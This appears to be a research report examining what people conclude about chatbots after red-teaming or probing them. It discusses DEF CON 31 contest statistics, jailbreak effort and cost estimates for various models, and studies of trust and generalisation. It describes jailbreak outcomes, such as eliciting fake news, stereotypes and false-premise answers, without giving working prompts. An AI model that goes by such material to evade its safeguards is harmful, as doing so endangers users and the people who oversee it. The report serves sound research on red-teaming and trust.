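Expertise seems to matter less when the aim is to expose bias. Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* describes a competition in which 52 people submitted 75 prompts that had drawn biased answers from chatbots. The researchers concluded that ordinary users' questions worked as well as experts' technical methods. They also found that only 53 of the 75 prompts produced similar answers across several models. The people who submitted the other 22 had received real biased answers, but perhaps ones that few other users would get.

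Players look for the failures that the instructions name. According to IMDA, Singapore's official contest asked participants to look for biased stereotypes in 2024 and leaks of private data in 2026. Participants in either year could easily have concluded that the failure they were told to look for is AI's main problem.

The wording of the instructions matters too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to detailed lists of harms. They then rewrote five instruction sheets that organisations had written for human testers, adapting each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI model used the resulting 45 versions to launch 22,500 attacks on five open models.

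Very general and very specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than moderately specific ones. Instructions with examples also did better, while those that defined the harm did worse. The attackers were AI models, so the size of these effects may differ for people, but people probably also pay some attention to what an organiser tells them to look for.

Organisers also decide what counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of requests that an earlier study had treated as harmful and found that many were not, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political category. A player who scores points for getting answers to harmless requests may come to see a useful chatbot as reckless.

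### DEF CON 31

The 2023 contest at DEF CON 31 shows that one event can produce several failure rates. Across its 21 challenges and eight models, 15.5% of players' conversations succeeded, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the counts behind that figure, and two other rates can be calculated from them.

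| Unit | Number | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Message from a player | about 82,000 | 3.3% |
| Conversation | 17,469 | 15.5% |
| Conversation submitted for grading | 6,384 | 42% |

The number of players' messages is estimated as half of the 164,208 messages that players and models exchanged. The slides give the share of submissions accepted as 45.39%, but the counts in the slides (2,702 of 6,384) work out to 42%. The three highest-scoring players had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%.

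Players submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded. ITPro Today reports success rates of 76% for getting a model to do a sum wrong, 61% for false geography, 45% for false legal information and 20% for excusing human rights violations. So the 76% means that graders usually agreed when players thought they had caught a wrong sum, not that the models got three in four sums wrong.

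Players also chose which challenges to attempt. The task of extracting a hidden credit card number drew 2,350 conversations, while the one about false information on citizens' rights drew 275. False information about rights is less fun to look for, but it could well matter more to the public.

The 15.5% figure also does not describe any particular chatbot. According to the organisers' report, as reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete products with additional layers of protection. The published data did not identify which company's model produced each answer, so nobody could use it to separate the strong systems from the weak.

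Still, some of what players found applied to ordinary use. The most dependable way to get a false answer was to ask a question that contained a false assumption. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, and the model wrote about the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, though Qatar is not a significant iron producer. A misinformed user could ask such a question without intending an attack, as the organisers' report warned. A player who remembered this, and not only the stolen credit card number, would have learned something useful about chatbots of that time.

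### Kind and wicked learning environments

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) provides a framework for cases where experience teaches the wrong lesson. It separates the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they use what they have learned. In a kind learning environment, the two settings match closely, and feedback is accurate and plentiful. In a wicked one, the settings differ systematically, or the feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

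A New York doctor in the early twentieth century was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other doctors could. The doctor felt each patient's tongue and predicted typhoid, and the predictions always came true because the doctor's hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. An attack game is similar in that the player causes the failures and then counts them as evidence of how often failures happen.

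Hogarth and colleagues use the example of a manager who hires people by test score to distinguish several kinds of mismatch. If the manager never hires low scorers, nobody finds out how well they would have worked, so part of the evidence is missing. If new recruits get special treatment that improves their work, the evidence is biased. If the manager judges people by their looks, which have nothing to do with how well they work, the evidence is irrelevant.

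Whether an attack game is a kind or wicked learning environment therefore depends on what the player wants to judge. It is fairly kind for someone who will attack the same system again. A player who wants to know how easily chatbots in general can be broken lacks evidence, because the organiser left out the systems that resisted attack. For someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's summary of a lease, nearly all the evidence comes from the wrong kind of question. Likewise, a year of trouble-free summaries would give very little evidence of how well the chatbot would withstand an attacker.

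An attack game can easily mislead players because its feedback is so good. They find out within seconds whether an attempt worked, and the result is nearly always correct. According to Hogarth and colleagues, people tend to assume that what they learned in one setting holds in another, partly because this is easy and partly because it is unclear how to adjust for evidence they never saw. They add that a larger sample may not help when the two settings differ systematically. Playing 500 rounds may therefore only make someone more confident in a mistaken conclusion.

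### How much effort an attack takes now

Systems have also changed a lot since the best-known games began. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, using an already public weakness. The second took them more than seven hours and a new method, roughly 40 times the effort. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. It also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

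Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reported that jailbreaking a model took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Times also varied by company, and some recent models took about 30 minutes to break while others took about five hours. Davies pointed out that a new model can look robust in its developer's safety report and then, within days, appear on social media producing something toxic. The report and the post can both be accurate because they concern different requests.

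Models with downloadable weights are different because users can easily remove the refusals and switch off any additional filters, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

By July 2026, the cost of jailbreaking a model differed widely between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's estimate that an attacker using automated random search would spend $58 to find one universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and the technical report gives $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

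These tests set a minimum standard and do not show that the two stronger models are secure. FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, as a patient human player does. Franco (2026) made hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to break Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, covering 7,826 harmful requests, and concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Both results can be right, because a model may resist every reusable attack and still comply with individual requests after enough attempts. Franco's paper also dates from June, before Anthropic put Fable 5 back into general use.

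Some lessons of the older games are therefore out of date, including the lesson that anybody can break a leading chatbot with a trick copied from the internet. Companies now block the exact wording of widely circulated attacks, as Timm and colleagues note, although adapted versions still work on the weaker models. Even at DEF CON in 2023, one of the most famous tricks failed in all 580 attempts, according to Axios. The success rates for eliciting wrong sums and invented mountain ranges describe that year's models and should not be quoted for current ones.

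One chatbot is also no longer representative of the rest. The cost of jailbreaking differs a hundredfold between models, so an organiser with a one-hour slot can largely determine whether participants will succeed through the choice of model and type of request. Participants who don't know this may think the result applies to AI in general.

It is still true that persistence helps an attacker and, less obviously, that a more capable model is not necessarily harder to break. Using attacks from its public contest with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the difference mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences, which a player cannot see from the chat window.

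## What people believe after trying to break a chatbot

An attack game shows players an unrepresentative set of failures, but that doesn't tell us what they conclude from it. Only a few researchers have asked ordinary people to attack or probe a chatbot and then recorded what they thought of it. The three most direct studies seem to disagree. In the largest, people trusted the chatbot more afterwards. In another, about a third of participants expressed astonishment at what the chatbot had produced, and a few said they trusted it less. In the third, participants said they had become more vigilant about AI, and their distress rose sharply.

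### Looking for problems and trusting more

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the US to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants could type whatever they liked, and they flagged any problem they noticed. Their 551 conversations were mostly about topics from their everyday use of chatbots. They often failed to find the problems they expected. They saw the chatbot as more trustworthy after the exercise than before it, whether or not they had found a problem. Even people who were sceptical at first could quite quickly come to trust it more.

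Some of the probing came close to jailbreaking, although this was not a jailbreaking study. *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an account by the University of Maryland, one of the universities behind the project, says that users often looked for "obvious" problems such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. Asking for bomb-making instructions tests a chatbot's refusals, but users can also test its ordinary use by asking for career advice and checking the answer for sexism.

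Many participants treated their session as a personal audit, according to the University of Maryland, and if the chatbot made no visible mistake they assumed it was reliable. How much a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on how good the auditor is. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has a certain bias, and that one of their conversations would expose the bias, if it exists, 10% of the time. After two conversations that reveal nothing, the chance that the chatbot is biased should fall only slightly:

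P(biased, given two clean conversations) = (0.5 × 0.9²) / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5) ≈ 45%

If each conversation had a 70% chance of exposing the bias, two that didn't expose it would justify lowering the estimated chance of bias to about 8%. The 70% figure is invented, but Tolsdorf told the university that lay users seem to lack effective strategies for probing systematically, especially for subtle harms such as implicit bias. These users probably put too much weight on audits that found no bias.

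People who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag problems. They may have overlooked bad answers or been more forgiving about what counts as bad. In either case, an exercise like this would be least useful to the people most likely to trust chatbots too much.

Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest two reasons for the rise in trust. Users tended to treat a chatbot's outputs as deliberate and reasoned, although the model generates them by probability and may answer the same question differently next time. A user who sees a refusal as a considered decision will expect the chatbot to refuse again. Users also judged trustworthiness by surface cues, especially how well the chatbot performed and how useful it was. The university's account also lists a professional tone, fast replies and citations.

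*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with accurate ones. Those who checked the citations more often, as measured by mouse movements, tended to rate the answers lower. Checking may have revealed faults, or people who already had doubts may have checked more.

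The increase in trust may also have had little to do with looking for problems, since two conversations with a capable chatbot might raise anyone's opinion of it. Showing that the probing itself caused the increase would require comparing these participants with people who spent as long using the same chatbot for ordinary tasks.

### Astonishment after a jailbreak

For *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked each to jailbreak GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, by getting it to help create a believable fake news story. All had used ChatGPT before. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking between 1 and 5 out of 10, and half rated it higher. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and the researchers did not tell them when an attempt succeeded.

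Fifty participants asked directly for the story, and the model refused every time. Many people then succeeded in other ways, including many self-described novices, though some novices never did.

Afterwards, the researchers invited participants to write down any thoughts about jailbreaking. Thirty-three (35.9%) said they were astonished that a seemingly secure model could be manipulated into harmful behaviour, and eight (8.7%) reported lower trust. Fifty-three (57.6%) called jailbreaking an urgent issue that needed stronger security and regulation.

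We can infer little from the 8.7% about how many people lost trust, because the survey did not ask about trust directly and the figure counts only those who thought to mention losing it. Some of the other 84 may have lost trust without saying so, and anyone whose trust had risen had little reason to bring it up after extracting a fake news story. The 57.6% is also a weak measure, because the researchers had just explained jailbreaking and had participants try it, so security was bound to be on their minds.

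The astonishment is more informative because it means about a third of the participants had probably underestimated how easily someone could jailbreak the model. The exercise may have made their judgment of this more accurate. But Yu and colleagues did not ask participants for estimates before or after the exercise, and some may have gone from underestimating how easy jailbreaking is to overestimating it.

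Far more people called for better security than reported lower trust, which makes sense because a model that writes fake news on request mainly endangers the people who read it, not the person who asked for it.

### Attacking stereotypes about one's own group

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, where many people consider such graduates inferior to those of prestigious universities in Seoul. After a 20-minute introduction to AI bias and red teaming, each participant had 45 minutes to get a chatbot to express this prejudice. Most chose ChatGPT. Participants judged that 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded and 16 failed, and they could not decide about the other 14.

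Participants filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the attacks. Their distress, which they rated from 0 to 100, rose by a large amount for a study of this kind (Cohen's *d* = 1.08, meaning the average change was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes). Negative emotions rose almost as much (*d* = 1.00). Participants also became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities (*d* = 0.71) and thought less highly of their group (*d* = 0.47). Their individual self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly.

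None of these questionnaires measured trust in AI, so the evidence about that comes from interviews. Most participants had known little about AI's dangers except that it can invent facts, and most were surprised at how readily the chatbot produced harmful stereotypes. One, who had come to rely on AI to find academic papers, said the session had shown that it was not always right. That is true, but a chatbot producing an insult on request is weak evidence for it. Others said they would treat AI's answers critically.

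At the same time, some participants took the insults as evidence of what people really think. One explained that because a chatbot's data reflects society, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Others briefly wondered whether the discriminatory statements might be true. The chatbot still sounded authoritative to them even though they had set out to make it say these things. So people can learn that a chatbot is easy to manipulate and still give too much weight to what they made it say. A single total score on a trust questionnaire could fail to show this.

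Refusals could have the opposite effect. One participant felt relieved when an attack failed and agreed with the chatbot's reasons for rejecting the stereotype.

Kim and colleagues screened out seven applicants who seemed at particular risk, but five of the 20 participants still reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Yet 14 participants wanted more than 45 minutes, and most said they would take part again. All were volunteers who had experienced the prejudice themselves, and many had joined to learn about AI's hidden dangers. The study had no comparison group, and because it did not follow up with participants later, it does not show whether the vigilance or the distress lasted.

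### What people notice when they look for failures

Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, told 17 teenagers to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and its search suggestions. An output counted as a break if the teenager thought it was incorrect, disagreed with it or considered it potentially harmful. All 17 found at least one. The researchers agreed with all 32 log entries that the teenagers marked as successes, whereas graders at DEF CON accepted only 42% of submissions. The difference may come mostly from the teenagers' looser definition of a break, since DEF CON players had to complete a set task. The study's agreement rate also does not measure how many failures the teenagers overlooked.

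Several teenagers found mistakes by testing subjects they knew well. One who crocheted noticed that the stitches in a generated picture were unrecognisable, and one who knew a lot about sharks noticed that the species was wrong. This skill is useful, but it may not extend to subjects they know nothing about, where they most need to know whether to trust an answer.

The teenagers then had a 15-minute lesson on bias and tried again. The share of their inputs that concerned race, gender or another aspect of identity rose from 0% to 36% in one group and from 23% to 68% in the other. Everyone had both the lesson and earlier practice, so the study cannot separate the two effects, but the lesson is the likelier cause of such a specific change. Several teenagers had said at the start that AI makes things up. The workshop seems to have taught them about another kind of failure, which is different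 from learning how often AI fails.

In *“GenAI Defaults to Bias!” Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025), 30 adults in groups of three played six seven-minute rounds of a party game about how generative AI responds to prompts. Before and after the game, they answered questions about AI's behaviour, and the researchers graded each answer as accurate, flawed or showing no clear understanding. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to scoring people's beliefs against the facts. But a player could give an answer graded as accurate by saying that image generators tend towards stereotypes, without knowing how often they produce one.

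*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) gives the most encouraging account. It describes students who at first accepted AI's outputs uncritically, then grew frustrated after failures that mattered to them. By the end of the course, they trusted AI in areas where they had checked its competence and verified its answers when more was at stake. That would mean they had become better at judging when AI is reliable. However, the evidence is teachers' observations over whole courses, and the paper itself calls for a randomised trial. A one-hour workshop might leave students frustrated without teaching them when to trust AI.

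### Why the results differ

Whether people managed to break the chatbot cannot alone explain the results, because trust also rose among people in the probing study who found problems. It could explain part of the difference between the studies if people trust a chatbot less after breaking it and more after failing to. Kim and colleagues' participants succeeded in most of their attempts, and many of Yu and colleagues' participants succeeded too, while those in the probing study often found nothing.

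People's prior expectations may matter more. Suppose Carla and Dev each probe a chatbot ten times and find one bad answer. Carla expected half of its answers to be bad, because two of the four she had seen earlier were. She has now seen 3 bad answers out of 14, or 21%, so she should trust the chatbot more. Dev expected 2% to be bad, because he had seen one bad answer in 50. His total is now 2 out of 60, or 3.3%, so he should trust it less.

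Many people in the probing study, like Carla, failed to find problems they had expected, while the astonished jailbreakers, like Dev, had presumably expected fewer failures than they saw. Both groups could have been responding sensibly to what they saw. Testing this conjecture would require asking participants how many failures they expect before they start.

The goal people were given probably also made a difference. People asked to find out whether a chatbot has problems can reasonably regard an uneventful session as a pass, while those asked to make it break a rule will see refusals as obstacles and need only one success to prove that the rule can be broken. The studies also differed in their chatbots, tasks and success rates, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the goal. To do that, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people using the same chatbot to one goal or the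 other.

The type of harm seems to explain the distress better than it explains the trust. The Korean participants faced insults about their own group, and one said that dealing with stereotypes about themselves had made them realise how harmful such stereotypes could be. But people can also lose confidence in a chatbot without seeing anything offensive. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a chatbot answered questions on subjects such as gardening and medicine. Participants' average rating of their intention to use it again was 3.58 after correct answers and 1.76 after incorrect ones. The ratings for willingness to recommend it were 3.32 and 1.60.

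That result makes the probing study more surprising, since its participants apparently gained trust even after finding a fault. A likely reason is that they also saw many good replies, which could outweigh one questionable reply in a long conversation.

Studies in which people simply used AI suggest that helpfulness has a large effect on trust. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports on students who tried GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, during a lecture. Afterwards, 49.3% said they trusted it more and 16.9% said less. Nearly half had never used it before, and students who gained trust mentioned learning about its features.

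*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found the opposite. People who used AI to help solve hacking puzzles had overestimated how much it would help, and they trusted its output less after the contest, though 44% still planned to use AI for security work. Participants in both studies were working with the AI rather than attacking it, and their trust seems to have depended on how useful it turned out to be.

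People who probe a chatbot are therefore partly trying out a product, and this explanation best fits the rise in trust. It also fits the Korean study, whose participants spent 45 minutes trying to get prejudiced answers and got little of practical use. If the explanation is right, organisers who let people explore a capable chatbot freely may end up promoting it.

### What trust questionnaires can detect

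Some of the disagreement may come from how studies measure people's views. Ratings collected from everyone before and after can show trust rising or falling, while optional comments record only what people choose to mention. But ratings can miss changes that people describe in words. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a tool that warned chatbot users about risks, 19 of the 32 people whose trust rating had not changed still said they had become more cautious or critical.

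People's general attitude to AI can also improve while their trust in a chatbot's advice falls. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), 12 people took part in a design workshop. Their average trust in chatbots' information or advice, measured by a single question, fell from 3.33 to 2.92 out of 5, while their general attitude to AI improved from 3.23 to 3.59. The group was so small that five people each lowering their answer by one point would account for the whole fall in trust.

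Longer questionnaires are not always better. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, in *How Reliable Are AI User Studies?*, tested several questionnaires on 122 people in the US. In a good questionnaire, answers to the questions correlate in the way its designers intended. The team discarded a widely cited 12-question scale of AI literacy because 47 of the 66 possible pairs of questions had only low correlations. A 12-question trust scale did better, but the answers supported three underlying factors instead of the four that its designers had reported.

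Those four factors were competence, reliability, integrity and benevolence. On a scale like this, a pleasant session could raise a person's total score by making the chatbot seem more competent or benevolent, even if the person still expected it to make just as many mistakes.

In their 2025 survey of 123 people, Tolsdorf and colleagues found a group of users who combined high trust with a moderate sense of risk, whom they named the Cautious Trusters. The most frequent users tended to report the highest trust and the lowest perceived risk. Frequent use may build trust, or people who trust chatbots may use them more, and a single survey is not enough to determine which.

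Researchers have also tested whether trust questionnaires respond to failure at all. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes a study in which people watched videos of AI systems that worked or failed. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. Any usable questionnaire ought to distinguish that chatbot from a sensible one. It might still not distinguish a chatbot with a 2% error rate from one with a 10% error rate, and users of current systems need to make that sort of distinction.

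A before-and-after comparison also needs a control group. In the trial reported in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), trust fell both among people who did the hands-on exercise and among those in the control condition, so measuring only the first group would have made the exercise appear to cause a drop that also occurred without it. A change in what people say about a chatbot also need not change how much it influences them, as the title of *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) indicates.

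Bets are a promising alternative to agreement scales. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people bet on a robot, watched a video of it at work and then bet again. The type of failure they saw affected how much their bets changed, but including a success in the video made no detectable difference. The study used a robot rather than a chatbot, but a bet commits a person to an expectation that researchers can compare with what the machine does.

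### Beliefs and real failure rates

None of these studies reports how the failure rate participants expected compared with the rate measured on the same chatbot, so none can show whether an exercise made participants' expectations more accurate. According to the University of Maryland's account, current ways of engaging with chatbots may create a false sense of security, and the participants' weak probing makes that plausible. But if they had expected unfair answers in half of all conversations and the true figure was one in fifty, they were right to trust the chatbot more. Similarly, the eight people who lost trust after jailbreaking GPT-3.5 may have corrected an overly generous view of the model, or they may have started to doubt it on questions it usually answered well.

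## How people generalise from one failure to a whole system

Someone who has just jailbroken a chatbot may conclude that its ordinary answers are unreliable too. How well a jailbreak supports that conclusion depends on whether unreliable chatbots are easier to jailbreak than reliable ones. Suppose half of all chatbots are careless with facts, and a player with an hour to spare can break 90% of the careless ones and 80% of the careful ones. After a successful jailbreak, the chance that the player's chatbot is careless is

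P(careless, given a jailbreak) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

In an invented example, a player thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is careless with facts, and then jailbreaks it. If players can break nearly every chatbot, careful or careless, the jailbreak is very little evidence about the chatbot's other qualities, and the estimate should stay near 50%. If players could break 90% of careless chatbots but only 30% of careful ones, the estimate should rise to 75%, and the player would have good reason to worry.

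A jailbreak supports other conclusions more directly. A single success disproves a company's claim that its chatbot will never reveal a password, and suggests that other determined people could get the password too. A successful prompt injection is a good reason not to let an agent act on strangers' emails. If the input could easily come up in ordinary use, like the questions with false assumptions at DEF CON, the player has also found a failure that could affect ordinary users.

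### Robustness and accuracy

Robustness is how well a system follows its rules when someone attacks it, and accuracy is how often its answers are correct. Developers improve robustness largely by training a model to refuse and by adding filters. Accuracy depends more on what the model has learned and on whether it guesses when it lacks the information to answer.

A jailbreak can be evidence that a model is accurate. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous only if they work, so a player who extracts working instructions has little reason to doubt the model's chemistry, even though it should have withheld the answer.

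Many of Yu and colleagues' participants got GPT-3.5 to write fake news, but the model was fairly accurate on some tasks. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. It answered 82% correctly, while the average person who took the test answered 67% correctly. A participant who inferred from the fake news that the model was worse than most people at school mathematics would have been wrong.

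The UK AI Security Institute found that, across models, scores on a science test were only weakly related to how well the models resisted attack. A science test measures only one kind of accuracy, but because the relationship is so weak, a jailbreak should usually change a player's estimate of a model's accuracy only slightly.

### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people generalise from one success or failure to other questions, a pattern they call the human generalisation function. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and mathematics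 to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model on the responses to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Both figures may be too high for random pairs, because so many of the training pairs were chosen for their likely effect, so the difference between the figures is more informative than their size. Reacting more to wrong answers can also be sensible, since an error is more surprising to someone who expects the AI to be right.

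People's predictions depended on the subject and apparent difficulty of the questions. A wrong answer about chemistry was likely to change their expectations about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom was not likely to change their expectations about arithmetic. People were unlikely to revise their estimate for a hard chemistry question after the model got a basic question about colour right, but were more likely to do so after it got the colour question wrong.

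People's inferences were often wrong. Llama 2 correctly tracked which positions three football players held as they swapped places, then failed on an almost identical question. Participants who had seen the first answer had become more confident about the second. To measure how much such errors matter, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models with the formula

Score = *y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

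Here *y* is 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the predicted confidence of a person who has seen the model answer one other question. The weight α sets how much it matters to avoid trusting a wrong answer. An α of 1 represents a user who will rely on the model when at least 50% sure it is right, and an α of 99 represents a user who wants to be 99% sure.

On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models for the 50% user (0.569) and lowest for the cautious 99% user (0.379). The difference for the 99% user was slight, as the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. Still, people could be more overconfident in a more capable model, because those who saw it succeed expected too much of it elsewhere. All eight models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

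None of these participants saw a model break a rule. If people treat a jailbreak like a wrong answer, they should lose trust mostly on similar requests, and seeing a chatbot reveal a password should barely reduce their trust in its recipes. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, a 2023 study, suggests they may generalise more broadly. It found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

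### Judging AI by what people find easy

Dreyfuss and Raux tested a more specific explanation for these mistakes, which they call human projection. People assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, so they treat a failure on an easy task as a sign of very low ability. This is often reasonable when judging a human, since someone who can't add two-digit numbers probably can't do calculus. But ChatGPT's success on the 414 mathematics questions had no detectable relationship with how many people got them wrong.

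In the experiment, 911 people predicted how ChatGPT would perform on these questions, and 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would. Each participant made a prediction for one question, learned whether the AI or the person had got another question right, and then revised the prediction. When predicting ChatGPT's performance, people relied on human difficulty about half as much as when predicting a person's (regression slopes of −0.32 and −0.65), although they should not have relied on it at all. They also lowered their expectations more after a failure on a question that humans find easy than after a failure on a hard one.

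In a second experiment, participants repeatedly assigned mathematics questions to either humans or an AI system and saw whether their choice succeeded. Humans did better on the easy questions (78% correct against 66%) and the AI did far better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy questions to humans and the hard ones to the AI. After 60 rounds of feedback, 34% of participants still gave every question to the AI when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". The share who split the work correctly was 55% with the chatbot and 73% with the black box. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people.

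Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes in which Dewey had answered the wrong question. Half saw mistakes that a person might have made, and half saw stranger ones. In the researchers' example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat is a more human mistake than advice on baby food, though neither helps. Other parents had rated both kinds of mistakes as equally useless, but the stranger ones reduced trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

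Jailbreaks often look strange because a competent person wouldn't fail in the same way. A receptionist who gave a stranger the safe's combination after an odd conversation would seem unfit for any responsible job, and a player who judges a chatbot by the same standard may decide it is unfit for everything. No study in this report tests this idea on jailbreaks, but it would explain why a silly exploit can seem more damning than a subtle factual error that does more harm.

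In a newer experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI tool that the researchers had rigged to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used the tool less when they saw more errors, but, contrary to expectation, errors on easy diagrams did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. This doesn't rule out a small difference. People may also care less about how strange an error is when they can see how often errors happen, and a player who gets one spectacular jailbreak cannot see that.

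### From one chatbot to all of them

People may also blame other AI systems for what one has done. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments on how people react when an AI or a human assistant behaves immorally. In the first, participants judged both the offender and its whole group more harshly, to a similar degree for chatbots and humans. In the second, with 684 participants, the offender had a personal name. People still blamed AIs in general for one AI's behaviour, but no longer did the same for humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may see AIs as more alike than humans are.

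If this applies to jailbreaks, telling an audience which chatbot is being shown may not stop them from thinking worse of others. But these participants judged morality, and a person can think a chatbot immoral and still trust its arithmetic. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a study more relevant to reliability, which found a "one bad apple" effect. After people had used several algorithms, poor performance by one made them less willing to use unrelated ones.

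Generalising in this way is sometimes reasonable. If several companies use the same underlying model, a weakness in one product may well exist in the others. But some leading models are far harder to jailbreak than others, so breaking one is poor evidence of how easily another would break.

### When an error comes and how bad it looks

Two people can see the same number of errors and still end up with different levels of trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people played either military operators or social media moderators and watched an AI system classify 14 images. Some saw no errors, and the rest saw the system flag one harmless image as dangerous. That error was either mild or severe, and came at the start, at the end or at a random point.

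Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.27 in the groups that saw mild errors and 3.03 in those that saw severe ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant complained that the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". Individual groups differed significantly only in the military setting. When the researchers excluded people who saw no errors, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

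Giving a severe error more weight makes sense if severe errors do more harm. Giving weight to an error's timing is harder to justify, because the system was right on 13 of 14 images whether it failed first or last. People who saw an early error had time to see the system get later images right. One moderator said it had gone from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

Attack games often combine the two features that reduced trust most in this experiment, since players look for serious failures and each level ends when they find one. However, Freel and colleagues' participants did nothing to cause the error. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) also cites a study suggesting that early experiences most influence which tasks people later give to a multi-purpose AI system. Players' trust right after a session may therefore depend most on the last error, though their first impression may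 matter most over months of use.

### Learning that an answer was wrong

A factual error can easily go unnoticed, unlike a successful jailbreak. In the *When Should I Trust This?* experiment, 5,151 people each saw a single chatbot answer. Some of the incorrect answers contained serious errors, such as five times the correct starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. Yet people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and that of incorrect ones at 3.63.

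The researchers told participants whether the chatbot's answer was right. Among those whose chatbot had displayed a confidence rating, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The trust question was about the chatbot's responses in general, so people drew a broad conclusion from one answer. Part of the difference is reasonable, because people who expect a correct answer learn little from getting one.

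*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) compared 50 people who used ordinary ChatGPT with 50 who used a version that always agreed with them, even when they were wrong. Participants had to consult the chatbot on the first of three factual questions and could ignore it after that. With ordinary ChatGPT, 47 people consulted it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 with the flattering version. Half of each group learned the correct answer after every question. Among users of the flattering version, reported trust fell significantly only in the half who learned the answers. With about 25 people in each half, this is weak evidence that learning the answers caused the drop.

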